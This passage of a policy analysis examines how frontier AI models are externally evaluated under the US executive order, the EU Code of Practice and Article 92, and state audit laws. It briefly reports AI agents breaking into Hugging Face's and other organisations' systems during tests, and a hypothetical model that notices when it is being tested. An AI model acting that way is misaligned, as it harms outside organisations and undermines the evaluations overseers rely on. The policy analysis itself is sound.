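The centre can test a model without an agreement if anyone can download the model's weights. It has done this with models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and published its assessments. But the most capable American models are closed, so the centre needs their developers' cooperation to test them.

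### What Executive Order 14409 adds

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA were to develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role in setting this up.

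The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

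An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Trump withdrew that draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. Thirty days is still longer than the ten business days METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. It is also longer than three weeks, and Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with less time than that find only obvious problems. But the government may get less than 30 days, since that is the maximum.

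The administration finished the framework by 1 August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of its contents, citing people briefed on White House meetings. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, where access would be limited to certain employees and logged in detail. Various officials would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials also encouraged companies to send models as close to release as possible. Results from a nearly finished model are more relevant to what the public will use, but the developer has less time to fix serious problems.

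*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) praises the benchmark as something a workable mandatory regime would need, because the government could use it to measure when a model had become dangerous.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is more critical, because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. Classified knowledge is one of the main advantages of government testing, but it also makes the tests hard for anyone else to check.

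### Whether a developer can refuse

On paper, developers can decline to take part. The order expressly rules out using its framework to create a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without statutory authority. The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline.

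Events in June made refusal look riskier. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the launch. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The centre is left-leaning, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view in June.

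These cases concern the release of models, and neither company is known to have refused a test. But the cases show that the government has other ways to hurt a company that displeases it. A developer deciding whether to hand over a model has to consider that, even if nobody makes a threat. This pressure could give an institute better access than its legal powers would, but the access would depend on who is in office and how they feel about the company.

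### American testing before British testing

The US government has also asked developers to submit models to American testing before the UK institute sees them. The order does not mention Britain, but its wording suggests the same sequence, since the government's 30 days come before release to any other trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners at all, and that the UK did not respond to requests for comment. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

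There is a reasonable case for letting the American institute test first. Most frontier developers are American, and a government might want to know what a powerful hacking tool can do before a foreign agency, even a friendly one, receives it. But the two institutes have jointly tested a model before its release, so security does not always require them to take turns.

If American officials use their full 30 days and the company wants to launch soon afterwards, the UK institute gets little or no time to test the model before release. It could still test the public version, but its findings would come too late to delay the launch. An institute that relies on voluntary access can lose its place in pre-release testing because of a decision its own government had no part in. More countries may soon face this problem. Germany decided in June to set up an AI security institute, according to LawAI,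 a legal research group.

### Money, staff and pay

The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Putting the Americans first could therefore make the UK institute wait for a civilian centre with less funding, although the NSA brings resources of its own.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees for auditing. They call this a first, rough approximation, but even so, the centre's budget of $10 million is far too small. They put the salary of a nuclear cybersecurity analyst at $122,000. At that rate, the centre could employ about 80 people if it spent nothing on computers, offices or pensions, and AI researchers usually cost much more. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, 20 times the centre's budget.

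Pay remains a problem because the people best able to test frontier models can earn far more by building them. Leadership has been unstable too. ABC News reports that the centre's director was out within days of being hired in April and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the centre.

These limits are not inherent in government. The UK's budget shows that a state can spend much more, and METR has produced influential work with a handful of people at a time. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, perhaps because it wants a capable tester or prefers one federal body to a different audit in every state. But the executive order relies on existing funds, and until Congress provides more, the centre will have to choose a few tests and leave the rest to others.

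### The dispute over political independence

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

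Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others reply that a centre closer to the president might gain influence and perhaps funding. The administration's complaint about coordination is also believable, because many agencies share the work under the executive order.

Nobody has published evidence that officials altered a finding. The centre already answered to a political appointee, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, so the move changes less than it appears to. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the centre renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect his directives and the administration's AI plan. According to the report Reuters relayed, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

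The centre's mandate also creates a conflict. The centre is supposed to test American models, but also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure US dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An alarming finding about an American model would make those other two tasks harder.

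Stein and colleagues define independence mainly as freedom from the company under audit, for example from its power to select and pay the auditor. The American centre has that kind of independence but little protection from the government of the day, which may have its own reasons to favour one developer or punish another. The current administration is in court with Anthropic over its designation of the company as a supply-chain risk.

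### What the public can check

Public scrutiny can keep a public body honest only if the public can see its work. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. NIST is, however, taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks such as attacks. Guidance on methods is useful to other evaluators, but it does not show whether a particular model passed.

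Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued for it on 1 September. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group supports rigorous testing but objects that the executive branch is deciding, without outside oversight, which companies can release products and which customers get them early.

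The 132 pages the government released first revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October the government withheld everything else it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index of those 60 pages of records, which include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. The government argued that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security and that it could not separate out any part for release.

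Some secrecy is justified. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government most. The case for hiding how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can contest it seems weaker. The Next Web reported that in August an official defended keeping the framework private while implying that it was unclassified. By October the government was relying on an exemption meant for classified information.

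### Deciding what other evaluators see

These institutes mostly receive access rather than allocate it. Each negotiates with developers for access to run its own tests. NIST's description of the American centre mentions voluntary agreements with evaluators as well as developers, but there is no public sign that the centre tells companies which outside evaluators to admit or what those evaluators may see. Under the White House accord, the companies hire their own auditors. Bills in Congress would have the centre license evaluators. The European AI Office has legal powers that neither institute has.

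The US government allocates early access to models, though mainly to organisations that would use them. Of the 30 withheld records, 28 are messages in which the government tells AI companies which trusted partners may have a covered model before its release. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists, so it seems that developers propose customers and officials clear them. The earliest message is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6.

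Officials could use the same procedure to clear evaluators, but they have not published criteria for choosing partners. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. That example is hypothetical, but nobody outside the government could currently rule it out.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a more open arrangement, in which NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does. The Defense Department would designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors for the classified benchmark. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

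This would put a second group of experts between the developer and the NSA, and would take some time and money. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already funds much of their work. The assessors would be better placed to catch a technical error in the benchmark than to resist the department if it wanted a particular answer.

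## What the EU Code of Practice requires on external evaluation and access

The European Union leaves developers to find their own outside evaluators, but the AI Act, which is binding law, also gives the European Commission's AI Office the power to examine models itself. The detailed requirements for using outside evaluators are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act.

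The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the market. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the providers of these models (usually their developers) to evaluate them and reduce the risks, but does not require any outside testing. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) adds that requirement. The Commission accepts the chapter as adequate for showing compliance with Article 55, although following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

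The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information.

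### When a signatory needs outside evaluators

Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment (Measure 1.2). The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Every assessment must cover any systemic risks the signatory identifies, as well as the four listed in Appendix 1.4: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

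Analysing a risk includes testing the model (Measure 3.2). Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent external evaluators must run tests in addition to those run by the company's staff, unless one of two exemptions applies. Because this duty refers to "the systemic risk", a company could need external evaluators to test for cyberattack risks but not manipulation risks.

The duty also recurs, because a signatory must repeat the full assessment when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and generally every six months for its most capable models (Measure 7.6). It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still valid.

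Using a model only inside the company does not trigger the duty. The Code calls for lighter tests throughout development, but these do not have to follow Appendix 3, so no outsider has to take part. This gap is serious because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

### Who is qualified, and who chooses

Appendix 3.5 requires evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, to have proper information security, and to agree to protect commercial secrets if their work requires access to any. Appendix 3.4 suggests what counts as expertise: a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, having developed a widely used test for the risk, or three years' work in the field.

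The glossary defines an independent evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. This does not clearly forbid the signatory from paying the evaluator. A large consulting firm could accept a fee without depending on it, while a small nonprofit that got most of its income from the same developer would probably fail the test. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's money, but its reliance on Claude Code could count as operational dependence.

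Under the Code, developers choose their own external evaluators. The Code creates no official list or accreditation of evaluators. In the Model Report it sends to the AI Office, each signatory must explain its choice with reference to the qualification criteria (Measure 7.4). The Office can therefore question a choice, but the Code does not require the Office's prior approval. The Office has since held a workshop on how to define evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

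### The exemption for a "similarly safe" model

A company can skip external evaluation for a risk if the new model is at least as safe, for that risk, as a "safe reference model". Appendix 2.1 sets the conditions for the reference model:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
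- The signatory knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The company then compares the two models under Appendix 2.2. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The models must also have no known differences, for example in design or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. The company must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its Model Report (Measure 7.3). If the reference model later loses that status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

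This exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, since scarce evaluators would learn little from repeating the work. But a model released before July 2025 can be a reference even if no outsider ever tested it. Nothing in Appendix 2 expressly prevents an exempted model from also becoming the next reference once it has completed the rest of the assessment. A company could then release a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, and reach much higher capabilities without an external evaluation. The main protections against this are the safety margin and the AI Office's reading of the reports.

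### The exemption for a failed search

The other exemption applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and cannot appoint any. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still cannot appoint any, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also justify its use of the exemption in the Model Report.

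The company can then release the model. The Code's drafters had good reason to allow this, because under a strict rule, a shortage of evaluators could block a model regardless of its risk. But the company also sets the terms of the job. If it offers little money or insists on controlling publication, good evaluators may turn it down, and the Code does not specify whether a search on those terms meets its requirement. The AI Office could object, but the company would normally give its reasons only when it released the model.

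### Access before release

Companies must give external evaluators "adequate" access, information, time and other resources, under the same terms in Appendix 3.4 that apply to their own testers. Access can be white-box, including activations, gradients and the raw scores the model uses to choose words. It can also include the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. All of this depends on what is "appropriate" for the test and on security. The information can include relevant training data, earlier test results and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins).

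Under Appendix 3.4, at least 20 business days of evaluation time is appropriate for most risks and methods. The company must also provide enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to help find software faults that would make the model look less capable than it is.

The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise it could learn the tests and train later models to pass them. People with access to unreleased weights may have to undergo background checks (Appendix 4.4).

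Appendix 3.4 does not mention interviews with staff or access to internal messages, so on paper, the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September goes further than the Code. The AI Office is now asking experts about embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

### Access after release, and protection for researchers

Once the model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the version on sale that is most capable with regard to the risk, its chain of thought where one exists, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The company can provide access through an API, on its premises or on hardware it supplies. Measure 3.5 does not list activations or gradients, so this access is shallower than pre-release access. The company again chooses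 the evaluators, using criteria that it must publish. By contrast, under EU law, national regulators vet researchers who seek data from large online platforms.

A model that is similarly safe for a given risk is also exempt from this requirement, but a failed search for evaluators before release does not exempt the company. A company that found no biology evaluator, for example, must still offer qualified biology evaluators free access after release.

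Measure 3.5 also protects evaluators. The company may not train its models on their tests without permission, or retaliate against them legally or technically for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten others. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure can delay or block publication for more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.

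These protections appear only in the measure on monitoring after release. Appendix 3.5 gives no such protection to evaluators who test a model before release, so their right to publish depends on their contract. Measure 7.4 requires the company to include their reports in the Model Report, but only to the extent that doing so respects confidentiality duties and leaves the evaluators in control of publication. The post-release protections also seem to cover only evaluators the company has selected, so a researcher who tests the public product uninvited could not safely rely on them.

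### A worked example

Suppose a signatory wants to release a model called Heron. Its predecessor, Egret, went through the full assessment a year ago and qualifies as a safe reference model. The signatory compares the two models on each of the four risks it must assess.

| Risk | Comparison with Egret | Outside evaluators before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Equal scores and no relevant differences | No, Heron is similarly safe |
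| Cyberattacks | Equal scores, but Heron can work alone for days with hacking tools | Yes |
| Loss of control | Heron is better at noticing when someone is testing it | Yes |
| Biological and similar attacks | Clearly higher scores | Yes |

The company opens a public call for 20 business days and appoints one evaluator for cyberattacks and another for loss of control. The only qualified biology group that responds has no staff free. The company documents its search, uses the failed-search exemption for biology and allows for more uncertainty in its own estimate of that risk. The two appointed evaluators then get 20 business days of access to Heron, including its chain of thought and a helpful-only version. Together, the call and the tests take eight weeks, not counting contracts, background checks or fixes.

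Now suppose the cyber evaluator reports that Heron can break into well-defended networks. Under Measure 4.2, the company itself must decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it may release Heron only if it decides that it is. It can disagree with the evaluator and still release Heron, provided that it explains in the Model Report whether and how the evaluator's input affected its decision (Measure 7.2).

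The AI Office should get that report by the day of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later (Measure 7.7). In the meantime, it must send an interim version that covers its reasons for going ahead but need not include the evaluators' own reports. Officials might therefore not see the cyber evaluator's findings until three weeks after the public began using Heron.

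After releasing Heron, the company offers free access to evaluators of cyberattack, loss-of-control and biological risks. If Heron has changed and is still among the company's most capable models six months later, the company normally updates the assessment. If the biology part needs new tests, the company must look for a biology evaluator again.

### What changed between the drafts

The first draft included a promise of "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and gave the AI Office and third-party evaluators as examples of who might do it, according to The Decoder. The final Appendix 3.5 no longer names the AI Office as a possible tester. The Office receives the Model Reports and may help small companies that struggle to meet the external evaluation requirement.

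The final text is also more exact than the earlier wording, "sufficient" testing, which could be read in many ways. Appendix 3.5 defines a qualified evaluator, gives a normal length for the tests through Appendix 3.4, and states when a company can do without external evaluators. Over the same period, the drafters shortened the Code. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk and the final chapter has ten, though fewer commitments do not necessarily mean weaker duties. By the third draft, the drafters had also dropped numerical performance targets and put more weight on reporting.

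In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs write that drafting it took several rounds of feedback from companies, civil society and experts, and involved difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They still consider it the best framework of its kind in the world. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face its duties, and asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years.

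### The Commission's own power to evaluate

*Article 92* of the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether its provider is obeying the Act, if the documents the provider has supplied are not enough. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it begins. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards before it asks for access.

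The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. Some may come from the scientific panel, whose 60 members it appointed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the practical details. A formal decision must state what access the provider has to give, by what means and by when. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging so that it cannot see what the evaluators are testing.

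The Commission picks experts through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts the expert has had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but has no veto.

The rule on past contracts guards against leniency toward a possible client, but it will raise questions about the independence of many of the best candidates, including METR, Apollo Research and Accenture. The regulation makes such contracts a factor to weigh rather than an automatic bar, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for experience.

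Under *Article 101* of the Act, a provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same maximum as for other breaches. Christoph instead puts the maximum for refusing access at 1% of turnover. The Commission must consider commitments made under a code of practice when it sets the amount. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market in urgent cases, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

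### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. There is no public sign that the Commission has carried out an Article 92 evaluation yet.

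In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after their AI agents hacked into outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. If the formal answers are also insufficient, the first condition for an Article 92 evaluation will be met.

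The Commission may not have the power to evaluate models before release. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption puts models still in testing outside the AI Office's authority. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), however, describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's power would be weakest before release, when outside evaluation could do most to prevent harm.

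The Commission had already found that voluntary access can be slow. OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic came under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission would ensure access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began. Stan reports that Anthropic agreed in June after months of requests, and on 10 September Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had received access. The approaching deadline may have helped, though American export controls on Mythos may explain part of the delay.

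### What is known about compliance

Outsiders can't fully check whether signatories follow the Code. Companies send their complete Model Reports to the AI Office, but they have to publish only summaries, with commercial secrets removed, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks (Measure 10.2). They don't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe model. Most public evidence therefore comes from what evaluators and companies disclose about particular tests.

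That evidence is mixed. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol matched the kinds of model access the Code lists, but METR had only half the Code's normal 20 days with Claude Opus 5.5, and outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had even less time. Neither case proves a breach, because the Code gives 20 days as an example of good practice and other evaluators may have had longer. Still, a company would need a good explanation if one of these short evaluations was its main external test for a serious risk.

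Anthropic and OpenAI kept control over publication in METR's tests, which also raises doubts about independence. A company could answer that the Code's definition covers only control over what an evaluator concludes, not over what it publishes. That reading may be valid, but it means the public sees conclusions that the developer has had a chance to change.

The Code has nonetheless become a standard for assessing developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 with the practices of eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies that have not signed. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

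### Which powers the EU leaves with developers

| Power | Normally, under the Code | If the Commission uses Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is qualified | The developer, applying the Code's criteria | The Commission |
| Assigning the evaluator | The developer, which must explain its choice | The Commission, after considering any objection |
| Setting access | The developer, which must make it "adequate" | The Commission, up to the level of employees |
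| Choosing scope and methods | The developer and evaluator, to a state-of-the-art standard | The AI Office and its experts |
| Paying | Not specified before release; evaluators get free access afterwards | Presumably the Commission |
| Controlling publication | The contract before release; a limit on delays afterwards | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| Settling disputes | The developer, which must report how it used the findings | The Commission, with EU courts able to review fines |

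The EU thus leaves developers with nearly all seven powers in ordinary cases, but requires them to account for how they use those powers. It can use most of these powers itself if needed.

The best defence of this arrangement is that the AI Office could not assign evaluators to every frontier model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the Office's evaluation unit, and Christoph thinks the supply of qualified independent evaluators is smaller still. Letting developers organise routine tests lets the Office's staff concentrate on cases where a company's report looks weak. The Code can also adapt as methods improve, because it requires state-of-the-art evaluation without prescribing a particular test.

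One objection to this arrangement is that the regulator may be too small to notice a weak report. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, nearly three times its size when enforcement began, and praised the UK institute for recruiting quickly and paying technical staff well. Christoph warns that enforcement could produce paperwork that satisfies the law but provides no useful safety information. Vague words such as "adequate" make this more likely, because a company can interpret them in its own favor until somebody objects.

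Timing is a more basic problem. Developers explain their choice of evaluator, the access they gave and any exemption in a document that reaches the AI Office at release or shortly afterwards. An official who spots a poor choice can demand a better evaluation, but by then people are already using the model. The Commission could fix much of this without changing the Act by asking signatories to submit their choice of evaluator and planned access several weeks before release. Developers would still make the choice, but the AI Office could object before the model is released.

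## The case for regulators who require, license or assign evaluators

A regulator that doesn't test models itself can still require developers to undergo an audit, restrict them to auditors it has licensed, or assign the auditor. Only assigning the auditor takes the choice away from the developer. American legislators have so far focused mostly on requiring audits and licensing auditors.

The argument for compulsion is that developers can leave a voluntary scheme when it becomes inconvenient, and those that never join may need the most scrutiny. A statute binds them all, and it can also set minimum terms for access and publication, which the White House accord doesn't set. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory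 independent safety standards for AI developers, even if these slowed development.

New York's RAISE Act shows how little a law about outside evaluation can require. It makes large developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but doesn't make them use any. Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, points out that a developer can comply just as well by using consultants who tick boxes as by using rigorous evaluators.

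### Licensed verifiers in competition

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed a theory called "regulatory markets". As LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises it, the government licenses private regulators, holds them accountable for safety standards, and makes AI developers pay for their oversight. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, favours a version he calls "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom has turned into model legislation. In most American proposals, the private body is an independent verification organisation (IVO), which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set requirements.

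Supporters argue that legislators and officials understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and that rules fixed in advance go out of date as the technology changes. They conclude that the government should decide what outcome it wants and leave the method to specialists who compete for business.

Suppose a government decides that no model may give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. One verifier might test this by having biologists question the model, and another by retraining the model to expose hidden abilities. Verifiers can win customers by finding faster or more accurate tests, without waiting for a change in the law, and this competition is supposed to improve the tests and lower their cost. A verifier should lose its licence if it passes dangerous models, so that verifiers don't compete on leniency.

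This works only if the government can tell when a verifier is lenient. It can count car crashes, but catastrophic AI accidents should be rare, and a careless verifier could go for years without a visible failure. To check, the government would have to retest some models itself or pay a second verifier to repeat the work. Either way, it would need some of the technical staff that the market was meant to make unnecessary.

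Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary scheme that gives participating companies a trusted certificate and more legal certainty. Independent verification organizations would examine the models with their own tools rather than check a company's paperwork. Fathom would make participation mandatory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, because it thinks the stakes are too high to leave it optional. It also concedes that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary part of the system better than the mandatory part.

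That is a large concession, because the federal bills concern the mandatory part. In a voluntary scheme, a certificate is worth having only if customers, courts and insurers trust it, so a developer has some reason to choose a strict verifier. Once the law requires a certificate, a developer that cares only about compliance will want the easiest one to get.

### What the laws and bills provide

The table covers four enacted state laws and four federal proposals. A dash marks a term that is unclear from the summaries of the law or proposal.

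| Measure | Is an audit compulsory? | Who qualifies evaluators? | Who picks the evaluator? | What access is guaranteed? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Yes, every year from 2028 | No licence; the developer applies the Act's criteria | The developer | "All materials reasonably necessary" | The developer, but not according to the result |
| California SB 813 (enacted) | No | A state agency designates IVOs | Whoever wants an audit | None | The assessed party may pay, but not according to the result |
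| California AB 1405 (enacted) | No | Auditors register with the same agency | Whoever wants an audit | None, but the auditor must report gaps | The assessed party may pay a reasonable fee |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted pilot) | No | The consumer protection department approves up to five IVOs | Typically the developer | — | Typically the developer |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year | The federal AI testing centre | Typically the developer | — | Typically the developer |
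| FRONTIER Act (introduced) | Yes, twice a year for the largest developers | The Commerce Department | Typically the developer | — | Typically the developer |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | — | Nobody; no licence needed | — | — | — |
| Amodei's November outline | Yes | — | — | Evaluators work inside the labs | — |

All four state laws leave the choice of evaluator to the developer. Even Illinois, which requires an audit, lets the developer choose the auditor within the Act's limits. The two federal bills appear to do the same, since LawAI reports that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers under the IVO frameworks it surveys.

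### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks.

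The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. No official approves the auditor beforehand, so the developer is the first to judge whether these requirements are met. Some cases will be hard to judge, such as whether Accenture's heavy use of Claude Code gives it a "financial interest" in Anthropic.

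The Act gives the auditor a right to see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, along with other necessary materials, but the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. "Materials" suggests documents and records, which is outside-the-box access. The audit provisions don't expressly entitle anyone to query a model without its safeguards or to question staff in private.

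The auditor's main job is to check whether the developer followed the rules and its own framework. The Act lists ten matters that a framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the developer sets the thresholds. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance by a company whose thresholds were far too high.

Schwab makes the same complaint about New York, where a developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework and so has a reason to promise little. She wants assessors to also repeat the developer's capability tests, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is adequate. She considers the last task the most important and the hardest, since no authoritative standard exists. Illinois goes a little beyond checking compliance by requiring a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls.

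The publication rules are fairly strong. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions as far as confidentiality allows, so it can't withhold a finished report because it dislikes the findings. But the audit provisions set no minimum term for an auditor and don't require a developer to explain why it replaced one before the report was finished.

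Illinois can compel an audit, but its officials may not see all the evidence behind it. The developer sends a redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the Act also allows redactions when they ask for access.

### California and Connecticut qualify auditors

California took nearly the opposite approach. In September 2026 the governor signed two laws that regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire them.

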